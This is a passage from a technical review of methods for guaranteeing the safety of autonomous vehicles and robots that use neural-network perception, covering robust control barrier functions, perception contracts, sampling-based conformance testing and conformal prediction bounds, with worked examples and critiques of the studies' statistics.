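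Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace the true state x with its estimate x̂ and subtract a margin:

a(x̂) + b(x̂)·u − ε(A + H + B‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

Here ε bounds the estimation error, ‖u‖ is the size of the command, and A, H and B are the maximum rates at which a, α(h) and b can change with the state. The true state is within ε of the estimate, so the margin covers the largest possible difference in these terms between the two. Any command that satisfies the new inequality at the estimate therefore satisfies the original one at the true state.

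For the car, A and B are zero because a given speed closes the gap at the same rate at every distance, and H is 0.5. If the distance estimate can be off by 2 metres, the speed limit at an estimated 25 metres falls from 10 to 9 metres per second, which is the limit for a car known to be 2 metres closer to the obstacle. B matters when the effect of a command depends on the state. For example, steering left helps a car avoid an obstacle on its right but not one on its left, so a strong steering command is itself a risk if the estimate of the obstacle's side might be wrong.

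Sometimes no command satisfies the inequality. A stronger command improves the left side by at most the size of b(x̂) per unit, but it also tightens the inequality by εB per unit. If εB is at least as large as b(x̂), steering or braking harder doesn't help, and the vehicle's own motion has to satisfy the inequality. When it doesn't, Dean and colleagues let the filter violate the inequality, with a heavy penalty on the size of the violation. The vehicle therefore always receives a command, but they acknowledge that the relaxed controller does not necessarily enforce safety.

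They also use the inequality to calculate how accurate perception must be. At each true state, a valid command is guaranteed to exist if ε is smaller than the larger of ‖b(x)‖/(2B) and (a(x) + α(h(x)))/(2(A + H)). Like a perception contract, this limit allows different errors in different states, and it indicates where to collect training images. In their error model, which they call simplified, one part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of nearby training images, so halving that part takes four times as many images. Machine learning analyses usually concern the average error, whereas the safety proof requires a bound at every point.

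In simulation, they used the filter to keep a Segway from tipping too far. A fixed camera watched the Segway, and a model trained on 800 labelled images estimated its position and tilt. With ε set to 0.2, the robust filter kept the Segway in its safe set, but a standard filter did not. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above ε, so the theorem did not strictly apply to that run.

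Like other invariant proofs, this proof covers a run of any length, but it assumes that a single measurement determines the entire state. A single image doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving. Dean and colleagues leave estimators that combine measurements over time, such as Kalman filters, to future work.

### Unfamiliar images and limited brakes

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most modified barrier functions still assume the controller knows the true state, and it proposes another inequality for estimated states. For those that allow for estimation error, the error bound usually comes from data that resemble the training data. An unfamiliar image can produce a much larger error.

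In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) adjust ε for each measurement. They pair the perception network with a method that scores how unfamiliar its input is. On calibration data with known true states, they find the largest ratio of error to score. During operation, they multiply this ratio by the current score to get the margin they use in Dean and colleagues' inequality.

They tested two scoring methods on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. One, a deep ensemble, trains several networks and measures how much their outputs differ. The other, SCOD, needs only one network and compares the network's sensitivity on the new input with its sensitivity on the training data. The perception network had been trained on small circular obstacles, but the test obstacles were much larger squares, triangles and stars. They ran each filter 1,000 times with the new shapes.

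| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive, with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive, with deep ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

In a second simulation, a four-legged robot with a camera faced a cube in fog-like light after training on spheres in clear scenes. It collided in 97 of 100 runs with the standard filter and in none with either adaptive filter.

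The absence of collisions is impressive, but the safety theorem doesn't explain it, because the theorem requires a margin that covers the error. With SCOD, the racing car's margin covered the true error in distance only 20.6 per cent of the time, so Yun and Azizan describe their safety assurances as empirical.

The calibration also leaves out examples with unusual scores, so that a few do not inflate the margin. According to Yun and Azizan, the problem cases have a very low score but a noticeable error, which means that the network was wrong on an input that seemed familiar. Such errors are the hardest for an adaptive margin to handle. When they kept nearly all the examples, the car with SCOD still had no collisions, but it got stuck in 71.7 per cent of runs. The low rate in the table therefore depends on leaving some of the network's confident mistakes out of the calibration.

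Limited actuators cause a different problem. Dean and colleagues place no limit on the size of a command, but real brakes are limited. In the obstacle example, suppose the distance estimate suddenly drops to 6 metres. With a 2-metre error bound, the inequality then requires the car to reverse at 0.5 metres per second. If the car can only slow down, no command satisfies the inequality.

*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) solves this by keeping an escape manoeuvre available at all times. Engineers choose a small backup set in which the vehicle is easy to keep safe, and a backup controller that can hold it there within the actuator limits. For a car, this could mean standing still at a safe distance. At every moment, the method predicts where the backup controller would take the vehicle from its estimated state. It surrounds this path with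 a tube wide enough to contain the path from the true state. The whole tube must stay in the safe set and end in the backup set.

The tube usually widens along the path. If the distance estimate may be off by up to 2 metres and the speed estimate by up to 0.5 metres per second, the predicted distance may be off by up to 4 metres at the end of a 4-second stop. For general nonlinear systems, the simplest bound grows exponentially with time, so van Wijk and colleagues consider it, in some cases, practical only for short predictions. They also derive tighter bounds, including one for linear systems.

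As in the earlier methods, an optimiser picks the safe command closest to the ordinary controller's command. If it finds no solution, the backup controller takes over, and the proof guarantees that this is safe. This improves on a filter that violates its own inequality when it has no valid command.

The guarantee still depends on an estimator whose error stays below a known bound at all times. For common estimators, van Wijk and colleagues can calculate this bound from limits on the initial error and the measurement noise. They suggest that for a camera-based estimator, the backup set could be a place with many visual features. Their simulations of a simple moving mass and a rotating spacecraft use no learned perception, so they don't show how to bound a neural network's error. The theory also leaves out disturbances such as wind, which the group addresses in separate work.

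### Adjusting the controller or the network

The methods so far need a bound before the design begins. Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2019), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, instead build up a model of the errors while they design the controller. Their method repeats three steps:

1. It computes a controller that is safe under the current error model, which at first assumes perfect perception.
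2. It runs this controller with the real perception software in a simulator, using a search program to look for conditions in which the vehicle violates its safety requirement.
3. It groups the perception errors from the failed runs into clusters, fits a lower and an upper limit to each cluster, and adds these limits to the error model.

The resulting model gives a range of possible estimates for each true state. It therefore has the same form as a perception contract, although failed runs determine its limits.

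They first applied the method to a lane keeper with reliable heading measurements and a camera-based estimate of its offset. The steering command was a weighted sum of the two, with initial weights of −0.5 for the heading and −0.8 for the offset. The search found failures that had not occurred in random simulations. After 11 failed runs, the method arrived at weights of −3.93 and −0.63. With these weights, the car relied mostly on its heading, and the search found no more failures.

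In the second case, a car had to brake for traffic cones without stopping so abruptly that the car behind would hit it. The controller used a network's distance estimate only when it was below a threshold. Above the threshold, the controller only slowed the car down after detecting the cones. The first design set the threshold at 25 metres. The network sometimes estimated less than this when the cones were much further away, which made the car slow down too early. The network also performed poorly when a broken-down car near the cones had a similar colour to them. Using 40 counterexamples, the method lowered the threshold to 16.5 metres, and the search again found no failures.

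The error model covers only the errors that the search has found. It assumes zero error outside the clusters, whereas robust control assumes the worst case. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a search that finds no counterexamples does not always mean that the controller is safe. The method therefore fits the controller to the known errors without bounding any that the search missed.

In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) keep the controller fixed and train the network to avoid the errors that are riskiest with that controller. They compute a risk function from a rough probability model of the network's errors. This function estimates the future cost of making a given error in a given state, averaged over either all outcomes or only the worst ones.

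An inverted pendulum, which a motor must keep upright, illustrates the risk function. Suppose the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians. If the network estimates 0.4, the controller still pushes the pendulum back towards the vertical, but if it estimates zero, the controller does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Ordinary training penalises the two errors equally because they are the same size, but the risk function assigns a higher risk to the underestimate. The lane keeper's contract has the same asymmetry.

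Corso and colleagues add the risk function to the training loss, which discourages risky errors. They also generate more training images in states where an error would greatly increase the risk. These are not always the most dangerous states, because in some of those a crash is inevitable even with perfect perception. With 50 training examples chosen this way, the pendulum stayed upright for all 500 time steps in every trial, compared with an average of 152 steps with uniformly chosen examples.

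Their main test was a system that detects other aircraft in camera images and tells its own aircraft to climb or descend. They simulated 1,000 encounters that would each end in a near mid-air collision without a manoeuvre. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally of each other at the same time. Training on risk-driven images alone led to 33 per cent fewer near collisions than training on uniformly sampled images. Adding the risk term to the training objective brought the reduction to 37 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from the choice of images, especially those in which the aircraft had just enough time to avoid a collision.

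The same idea might help a network conform to a perception contract, which also tolerates harmless errors. Corso and colleagues did not test this, and they state that their method gives no safety guarantee. The method needs no bound on the error, but it needs the initial error model, which they fitted to the detection rate of the ordinary network. In this model, the chance of missing an aircraft depends only on the current state, so a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. If the real detector misses the same aircraft for several seconds because it blends into the clouds, the risk function can underestimate the danger of the first miss. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that assuming memoryless perception limits the method's use with systems that filter their estimates over time.

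## Testing perception against a contract with sampled images

Engineers with a contract, or an error bound for a robust controller, must still check whether the real perception software stays within it. They usually place a simulated or real camera at known positions, run the software on the images, and count how many estimates satisfy the contract. The Illinois researchers have run such tests for a car, a farm robot, a landing aircraft and two drones. Most of the images came from simulators, which supply the true position with every image.

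### Lane keeping and crop rows

Hsieh and colleagues tested LaneNet in Gazebo, a robotics simulator, with a model of a small electric car. The images showed roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. Each cell in their grid of offsets and headings had its own contract, a ball around the network's average output. For each cell, they collected at least 300 test images, choosing the car's position, the road and the lighting uniformly at random, and computed the share of the network's estimates that fell inside the cell's ball. The finest grid had 160 cells, so it required at least 48,000 images.

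Several cells in that grid scored above 90 per cent, while others scored close to zero. Scores rose when the test images showed only two-lane roads, because LaneNet's estimates vary less when the road varies less, so more of them fall within a ball of a given size. A score therefore depends on the mix of images as well as on the network and the contract. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading it as the probability that the car is safe, since nobody knows how their random mix of images relates to real driving.

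The other test system, CropFollow, steers a farm robot between rows of plants. A ResNet-18 image network estimates the robot's heading and its distance from the middle of the row, and the robot hits the plants if it strays more than 38 centimetres from the middle. The test images came from five simulated fields, three with corn at different stages of growth and two with tobacco at different stages. They covered offsets of up to 23 centimetres and headings of up to 30 degrees, beyond which the network becomes very inaccurate. The pattern was almost the same as on the road. Finer grids gave higher scores, and scores were low both where the robot was far from the middle and pointed away from it and where it was almost exactly on course.

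The low scores for a vehicle on course come from the invariant rather than from a perception failure. The invariant requires that the tracking error never grow, so it allows almost no perception error near the centre. In the hand-worked lane keeper without wind, suppose the network's errors are spread evenly up to two centimetres in either direction. A quarter of its estimates would break the contract one centimetre from the centre, and none would half a metre away. The weaker invariant removed these low scores but not the ones at the outer edge. A low score can therefore mean either that perception is bad or that the contract is too strict, and engineers have to examine the errors to find out which.

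Hsieh and colleagues also tested whether a contract describes the network well enough to replace it. In 50 simulated drives of three seconds each, starting 0.6 to 0.9 metres from the lane centre, they fed the controller a random point from the ball at every step instead of LaneNet's estimate. The average tracking error was close to that of the car with LaneNet. This is good evidence about average errors, but drawing a new random point at each step can't reproduce network errors that persist for a second, and an average over 50 drives could hide the difference.

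### How many images a test needs

A score from 300 images is only an estimate of the share that an unlimited number of images would give. Call the true share p and the measured share p̂. If the n samples are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the measured share is too high by ε or more:

chance that p̂ ≥ p + ε is at most exp(−2nε²).

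Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen risk δ and solving for n gives the formula that Li and colleagues use to decide how many images to sample:

n = −ln(δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.01, the numerator is 4.605 and the denominator is 0.0002, so n is about 23,000. With that many independent samples, one can be 99 per cent confident that the true share is at most one percentage point below the measured one.

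| Margin ε | Risk δ | Samples needed | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.062 | 0.1 | 300 | One lane-keeping cell |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | about 5,760 | Racing drone |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | about 23,000 | The example above |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | about 34,500 | Automated landing |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | about 2.3 million | A tenfold smaller margin |

The formula is attractive for perception because it doesn't include the number of pixels, the size of the network or the number of weather conditions. Increasing confidence by cutting the risk from 0.01 to 0.001 takes only 50% more samples, but cutting the margin tenfold takes a hundred times as many.

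The confidence applies to each score separately. With 300 images, a cell in the lane-keeping grid has up to a 10 per cent chance that its true share is more than 6.2 points below its measured share. On average, then, up to 16 of the 160 cells could fall short by more than that margin. Being 90 per cent confident in all 160 at once would require a margin of about 11 points.

### Images from simulated drives

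Astorga and colleagues learned their contracts from evenly sampled images (7,733 for the farm robot), then tested the contracts in states that the vehicles reach while driving. They simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds with the lane-keeping car and 400 runs of 10 seconds with the robot. These produced at least 320,000 pairs of true and estimated percepts for the car and more than 80,000 for the robot.

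Such data are more realistic, because perception errors affect where the vehicle goes next. But they contain less information than the same number of independent samples, because two frames a twentieth of a second apart show nearly the same road. Treating all 320,000 pairs as independent gives a margin of 0.3 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence. Counting each drive as a single sample, which is safe however closely its frames resemble each other, gives a margin of 5.4 points.

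The scores below are for the weaker invariant. A region is "clean" if every training estimate in it preserved the invariant. The ranges cover two sets of decision-tree tests.

| System | Clean regions | Other regions |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeper | 99.9% | 80–89% |
| Farm robot | 100% | 83–99% |

Astorga and colleagues' figures measure how often the contract classified a pair correctly, rather than how often the network's estimates conformed to the contract. A dangerous estimate that the contract rejects counts as a success, so the score could be 100 per cent even if the network made a dangerous error in every frame. A correct contract never accepts a dangerous estimate, so its only mistakes are rejections of safe estimates, and the conformance rate cannot exceed the score.

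The decision trees also did better than balls on unfamiliar roads. Astorga and colleagues built both kinds of contract from images of one road type and tested them on three. In clean regions, the trees classified 99.9 per cent of pairs correctly on average, and the balls 96.4 per cent. In the other regions, the figures were about 96 per cent for the trees and 57 per cent for the balls. A better-shaped contract therefore accepts more harmless errors, but it does not help with the dangerous ones.

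In 10 of the lane keeper's 40 regions and 11 of the robot's 25, at least one training image led to an estimate that broke the invariant. No correct contract can allow such an estimate, so that network cannot fully conform in those regions. Because no number of good images can rule out a bad one, Astorga and colleagues propose to keep checking the contract on vehicles with special sensors that measure the true position. Each check takes about three milliseconds.

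### Automated landing

Li and colleagues' landing system uses a network called U-Net to find marked points on the runway in the camera image, then computes the aircraft's position from those points with conventional geometry. In their 2023 study, the images came from the Gazebo simulator. Ambient brightness ranged from 0.2 to 1.2, where 1 is normal, and the sun's angle to the runway ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 radians.

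They aimed for a conformance rate of 90 per cent with a margin of one point and a risk of 0.1 per cent. The formula requires about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. After 12 rounds of narrowing the conditions, the contract contained 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates. They then simulated 30 landings under the remaining conditions, and the contract contained 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates, or 98.6 per cent. The network and the contract were the same in both cases, so the difference of six points comes from where the aircraft was when the camera took the images.

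All 30 landings met the safety requirement, but in one the aircraft left the reachable set that Li and colleagues computed from the contract. This cannot happen if perception conforms to the contract and the aircraft model is right, and they attribute it to perception not conforming. The aircraft was still safe because the requirement also allows some states outside the reachable set.

For the racing drone, a simulator rendered photorealistic images of a real laboratory under varied fog and light. Perception was so sensitive that Li and colleagues aimed for a conformance rate of only 70 per cent, and the final contract contained 72.4 per cent of the samples. Even so, the drone flew safely in all 20 simulated flights under the conditions that the algorithm kept, and 93.6 per cent of the estimates on those flights were within the contract. Under conditions that the algorithm had removed, the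 drone violated the requirement in 19 of 20 flights.

That contrast is the best argument for sampling. More than a quarter of the samples fell outside the contract, so it proved little about the drone, but fitting it revealed the fog and light conditions in which the drone fails. The landing study's finding about sun glare, which an engineer might not have thought to test for, came from the same process. Both results are useful without full conformance, because engineers can confirm a suspected bad condition by flying in it.

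Li and colleagues (2025) varied the brightness of their Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare from 0.6 to 1 and the snow level from 0 to 0.4. These images add real scenery, which Gazebo lacks, but the two conditions cover little of what appears in camera images during an approach. Rain on the lens, a closed runway or a row of parked aircraft would each need its own samples.

Both studies also misapply Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes that the contract is fixed before the samples are drawn. Li and colleagues fit the contract to the samples and then use the same samples to bound its conformance rate. The fitting step chooses the radius so that the target share plus the margin, 91 per cent in the landing study, falls inside, so finding 91 per cent inside afterwards is to be expected. With simple formulas and 40,000 samples the resulting error is probably small, but the stated confidence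 does not follow. Scoring the finished contract on fresh, independent samples would fix this. The 30 simulated landings provide fresh data, but their frames are not independent.

### From most samples to every state

Suppose a test avoids all these problems and establishes a conformance rate of 99 per cent. The definition of a contract still asks for something else. In the notation of Li and colleagues, o(x, e) is the estimate in state x under conditions e, and conformance means that

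o(x, e) is in M(x) for every state x and every condition e.

The test shows that o(x, e) is in M(x) for at least 99 per cent of the pairs (x, e) drawn from a chosen distribution. This allows one failure in a hundred, so it does not establish that o(x, e) is in M(x) for every pair.

If perception satisfies the contract on 99 per cent of frames, a run of 1,000 frames will contain ten violations on average. If violations were independent, the chance of a run without any would be 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 per cent, so almost every run would fail to meet the conditions of the safety theorem.

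The rate also doesn't show how the violations are spread. One network might err in a random 1 per cent of frames on every approach, while another errs in every frame in low sun and in no others. If low sun makes up 1 per cent of the sampled conditions, both networks score 99 per cent. An aircraft could probably survive the first network's scattered errors, but with the second, one approach in a hundred would have no usable perception from start to finish.

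This second pattern is plausible under the landing study's model, in which the light and the sun's angle stay constant during a landing and the perception software always returns the same estimate for the same state and conditions. An aircraft that begins its approach in bad light therefore stays in it, and an estimate that is wrong at one moment is likely to be wrong at the next, since the aircraft has hardly moved. Li and colleagues reduce the risk by computing a separate conformance rate for each small range of light and sun angle. That would expose the second network, but only because they varied the sun's angle. The resulting map does not show causes of failure that they did not vary, such as worn runway paint.

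More samples can narrow the gap for a run of known length. A violation rate of at most one frame in 100,000 is enough for a run of 1,000 frames to be free of violations with 99 per cent probability, however the errors depend on each other. Proving this rate with the formula above would take about 23 billion samples. If the test finds no violations, a more direct calculation needs only about 460,000. If the true violation rate were above ε, the chance of n samples in a row without a violation would be below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which for ε = 0.00001 falls to 1 per cent at that number of samples.

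A large simulation could produce that many images, but the contract would have to contain every one of them. The controller may no longer be safe under a contract that large, so Li and colleagues let theirs leave some images out. The calculation also assumes that the frames of the run come from the same distribution as the test images. An hour's drive at 20 frames per second would need about 33 million clean samples, and those would not cover the next hour. Sampling alone cannot establish conformance over all states, because bad states can always lie between the samples. Dean and colleagues covered the states in between by assuming that the error changes smoothly from one position to the next, but that assumption has to be justified.

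### What the soundness theorem establishes

Li and colleagues (2025) state that their algorithm is sound, meaning that any contract it returns is a Lyapunov perception contract for the real system. Their theorem is not probabilistic, so they are claiming conformance in every state and condition.

The algorithm, however, checks only correctness. It fits the radius to a chosen share of the samples, so some samples will normally lie outside the contract it returns. Each of these is a counterexample to the conformance clause, so the theorem cannot hold as printed. In the 2023 study, which used the same fitting step, 7.6 per cent of the samples fell outside the contract.

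The algorithm establishes a weaker but still useful result. The aircraft converges on its path if perception conforms to the contract in every state and condition, and, apart from the reuse of samples, perception conforms in a known share of cases with a known confidence. These two results do not combine into a probability that the aircraft converges, because the proof does not cover a landing with even one violation. The 2023 paper is worded more carefully. Its theorem claims only that the contract satisfies the safety requirement, and a separate statement adds that the aircraft is safe if perception conforms to the contract throughout the reachable states.

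All of this also depends on the sampling distribution matching the conditions of use. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and call for methods that detect when conditions have changed. Peper and colleagues object more broadly that guarantees in this field tend to assume either bounded errors or a single known distribution, which limits where they are valid.

### Inverse contracts on a real quadcopter

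In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra measured how much a change in conditions can matter, using a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad at an unknown position. Since the quadcopter has only an estimate of that position, they learned an inverse contract, which maps the estimate and the vehicle's own state to an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position.

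The perception software was a standard program, not a neural network, that locates a printed marker similar to a QR code in the camera image. Sun and colleagues trained a small network as the inverse contract, using 5,000 pairs of true and estimated positions from flights in a six-metre-wide room. Cameras on the walls tracked the quadcopter precisely to provide the true positions. The training penalised ellipsoids that missed the true position, and also large ones, because an ellipsoid the size of the room would always contain the true position but would not help locate the quadcopter.

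Most of the perception error came from timing, because the program combined the quadcopter's tracked position with a slightly older camera image. Sun and colleagues could increase this lag by changing the size of the camera's buffer. They trained the contract at a buffer size of 1 and then tested it at five sizes in manual flights of about 300 measurements each.

| Camera buffer size | True position outside the ellipsoid |
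|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19% |
| 2 | 0.93% |
| 3 | 2.05% |
| 4 | 4.07% |
| 5 | 11.05% |

(One miss in 300 would be 0.33 per cent, so the sample behind the first figure must have been larger.) Changing a single software setting raised the failure rate almost sixtyfold. The setting changed only the age of the images, so each image would have looked the same at every setting, and a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images would have had nothing to detect.

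Sun and colleagues also prove a bound on the failure rate that accounts for fitting and scoring on the same data, which the landing studies do not. The bound is the sum of the average training loss, a chosen margin, and 12(L/α)√(P/N), where P is the number of parameters in the network, N is the number of training pairs, L measures how strongly the parameters affect the result, and α is a constant of the training method. The connections between the network's two hidden layers alone account for 8,192 parameters, more than the 5,000 training pairs. Unless L/α is below about 0.065, the third term exceeds 1 and the bound is uninformative, because a failure rate cannot exceed 1. For a network of this size, the test flights are probably better evidence than the theorem.

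To land, the quadcopter took a measurement and computed the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid fitted into a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high, the quadcopter flew to it and switched off its motors. Otherwise it moved closer and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 trials. With a tiny fixed ellipsoid, which amounts to trusting every estimate, it failed in 9 of 10. The comparison is convincing evidence that it helps to know when to distrust a measurement. Ten successes are limited evidence of reliability, however, since a system that succeeds only three times in four would land safely in all 10 trials about once in every 18 sets of 10.

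### Correcting estimates during the drive

Miao and colleagues applied the same inversion to adaptive cruise control, in which a car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Their study appeared as a preprint in September 2026, but a draft with the same results was on Miao's website by 2024. Miao also reported the results in a master's thesis, *Safe Autonomy*.

The car drove in the CARLA simulator, using LaneNet to detect the lane and YOLOv8n, a small object detector, to detect the vehicle ahead. The 54 scenarios combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The car was safe in all of them when it used true percepts. When it used the networks instead, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather. In the other 45, all with fog and rain, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

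To correct the estimates, Miao and colleagues collected 5,000 pairs of states and estimates during three hours of driving in 20 kinds of weather. They used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, which can produce different outputs for the same input. The method uses this network to generate a set of possible true states, then picks the riskiest. The correction rescued 33 of the 45 scenarios, or 73 per cent, and the car also stayed safe in the nine that were already safe. Drives became 2.8 per cent longer on average, so the car did not become safe just by crawling or stopping.

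On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. This conformance rate describes perception on a set of samples. One cannot calculate the 73 per cent from it, because whether the car crashes also depends on what the controller does with perception errors and where it takes the car next. All three controllers used the same networks and correction on the same tracks in the same fog and rain, but the correction rescued 15 of 15 scenarios with a simple geometric steering rule, 12 of 15 with a version of the lane keeper's rule from Hsieh and colleagues, and 6 of 15 with a rule that steers towards a point further along the path.

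The training data may have made this worse. Miao and colleagues collected the data while a safe controller drove, so it probably includes few of the states a car reaches once its controller has begun acting on bad estimates, which is when the correction matters most.

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 failed scenarios to sets that missed the true state. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. With a containment rate of 91.2 per cent, the set probably also missed the true state at some point in many of the 33 successful drives, so a miss alone doesn't distinguish a crash from a safe drive. How long the misses lasted and where the car was at the time might do so, but the study reports neither.

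Another weak point of their safety theorem is its assumption that any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. That is plausible for braking behind another car. Their steering example, however, measures risk by distance from the lane centre, so cars at the left and right edges are equally at risk but need opposite commands. If the set of possible states includes both sides of the lane, acting on the riskiest state can steer the car the wrong way, even when the set contains the car's true state.

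## Statistical error bounds that hold for a whole run

Engineers can bound the probability that perception conforms to its contract throughout a drive by treating whole drives, rather than frames, as data points, since per-frame conformance rates don't give this probability. The usual method is conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound a new one and works for any network and any distribution of errors.

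### The quantile rule

Suppose engineers drive the lane keeper 99 times and record the largest error in the estimated offset on each drive. They want a bound that has at least a 95 per cent probability of covering the largest error on the next drive. They sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and use the 95th as the bound.

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, give the general rule. Each of K calibration cases has a score, here the largest error, and δ is the probability of failure that the engineers accept. The bound is the p-th smallest score, where

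p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up to a whole number.

The proof assumes only that the K + 1 scores, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are always exchangeable. In the example, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest. If it is, it cannot exceed the 95th smallest of the other 99.

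If p is larger than K, there is no such score and the bound is infinite. For δ = 0.05, a finite bound requires at least 19 drives, and with exactly 19, the bound equals the largest error on any of them.

The 95 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new drives. For a particular set, the true probability can be somewhat higher or lower. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* that this probability follows a beta distribution that narrows as the set grows. Its standard deviation is about 2 percentage points with 99 calibration drives and about half a point with 1,999.

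### Why the data points must be whole runs

Consecutive frames are not exchangeable, because errors in neighbouring frames tend to be similar and shuffling the frames would destroy that pattern. If engineers calibrate on 10,000 consecutive frames from one sunny afternoon, the rank argument doesn't apply to a frame from the next drive.

Whole drives can be exchangeable even though their frames are not. Engineers draw the starting position, road and weather afresh for each drive from the same distribution, and reduce each drive to a single score, such as its largest error. The proof compares only these scores and makes no assumption about the frames within a drive, so errors can be scattered, come in runs or persist because a filter carries them forward. If the network sticks at "centred" for three seconds on some drives, those drives get high scores, and the bound reflects how often this happens.

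The drawback is that each drive provides only one score, however many frames it has. Adaptive conformal prediction avoids this by adjusting its bound as new errors come in during a single drive. Its guarantees hold only on average over a long time, which Cleaveland and colleagues consider too weak for self-driving cars. All the failures could fall within the same few seconds and the average would still meet the guarantee. The method also needs to know the true value after each estimate, and a car steering by camera doesn't have it.

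### Different bounds at different times or places

The largest error on a drive gives the same bound at every moment, so if perception is off by half a metre in one bend and by 10 centimetres elsewhere, the bound is looser than necessary outside that bend. A simple remedy is to apply conformal prediction separately at each of the T time steps and combine the results with the union bound, by which the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. To keep this sum at α, each step is allowed a failure probability of α/T, which means a confidence of 1 − α/T.

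For α = 0.05 and T = 100, the bound at each step must hold with a probability of 99.95 per cent. A finite bound then requires (K + 1) × 0.0005 to be at least 1, where K is the number of calibration runs, so engineers need at least 1,999 runs. With exactly 1,999, the bound at each step is the largest error that any run had at that step. For an hour's drive at 20 frames per second and the same α, they would need at least 1,439,999 calibration drives of an hour each.

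The union bound holds whatever the correlation between steps, but it is loose when violations tend to occur together. If a patch of fog causes 50 violations on one drive, the sum counts that one failed drive 50 times.

Cleaveland and colleagues avoid the sum by giving each run one weighted score,

R = the largest of w₁R₁, w₂R₂, …, w_T R_T,

where R_t is the error at step t and w_t is its weight. If conformal prediction gives a bound C for R, the error at step t is at most C/w_t, at all steps at once. Suppose errors are usually around 0.1 m at the start of a run and 0.5 m at the end. With weights of 5 and 1, both contribute about 0.5 to the score, and the bounds come out near 0.1 m and 0.5 m. An optimiser chooses the weights on a separate set of runs, because fitting them to the calibration runs would break exchangeability.

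They tested this on predictions of simulated pedestrians' positions over 20 time steps and a simulated F-16's altitude over 25 time steps. The bounds were meant to contain 95 per cent of runs. On average over 100 trials, the weighted bounds contained 95.6 per cent of the pedestrian runs and 95.3 per cent of the aircraft runs. The union bound contained 99.5 and 99.3 per cent, so it was wider than needed.

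Perception errors often depend more on a car's state than on the time since it started. A camera image blurs at high speed no matter when the car reaches that speed, and two cars can be in quite different places after three seconds. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, therefore divide the possible states into M regions, such as ranges of position. A run's score for a region is its largest perception error in that region. Each region's bound may fail with probability α/M, so the union bound sums failure probabilities over a few regions instead of many time steps. For α = 0.05, seven regions need at least 139 calibration runs, whereas 90 time steps need 1,799. A longer run doesn't add regions, but it allows more chances for a large error in each one.

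The December 2025 follow-up by Geng, Waite and colleagues, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, lets each region have its own failure probability, as long as the total is α. A region with erratic errors can then have a larger share of α, which tightens its bound. In both studies, a search program places the boundaries between regions, using runs that the engineers set aside for this. It prioritizes tight bounds in regions that the vehicle visits often or early, because uncertainty at the start of a run spreads to every later step.

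### From error bounds to reachable sets

These bounds form a perception contract. At state x, the contract allows any estimate whose error is at most H(x), the bound for the region that contains x. Conformal prediction ensures that perception satisfies the contract at every step of a run with probability at least 1 − α.

Waite and colleagues combine this with an ordinary worst-case calculation. Starting from the set of all initial states, they replace the network's output at each step with the true percept plus any error up to H(x), then compute every command the controller could issue and every state the vehicle could reach. For the hand-worked lane keeper, a car within r metres of the centre is within 0.5r + 0.5H + 0.1 metres after the next image. If H is 0.3 m everywhere and the car starts within 0.2 m of the centre, the successive limits are 0.35 m, 0.425 m, 0.4625 m and so on, and they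 never exceed 0.5 m.

The vehicle can leave these reachable sets only if an earlier error exceeded its bound. When α is 0.05, an error exceeds its bound in at most 5 per cent of runs, so the vehicle stays inside all its reachable sets with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Correctness and conformance together therefore give a lower bound on the probability that the whole run is safe.

The regions slow the calculation because when a reachable set crosses a boundary, its two parts have different error bounds and the software has to follow each as a separate branch. The branches can multiply at every step. Waite and colleagues delete branches that lie entirely inside others. Geng and colleagues also merge similar branches, and merging saves time but enlarges the sets.

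### The mountain car and the racing car

Waite and colleagues tested their bounds on the mountain car, a standard problem in machine learning. The car is too weak to climb the hill on its right, so it must first reverse up the hill on its left to gain speed. One network estimates the car's position from images of 400 by 600 pixels. A second, small network controls the thrust, using that estimate and the car's true speed.

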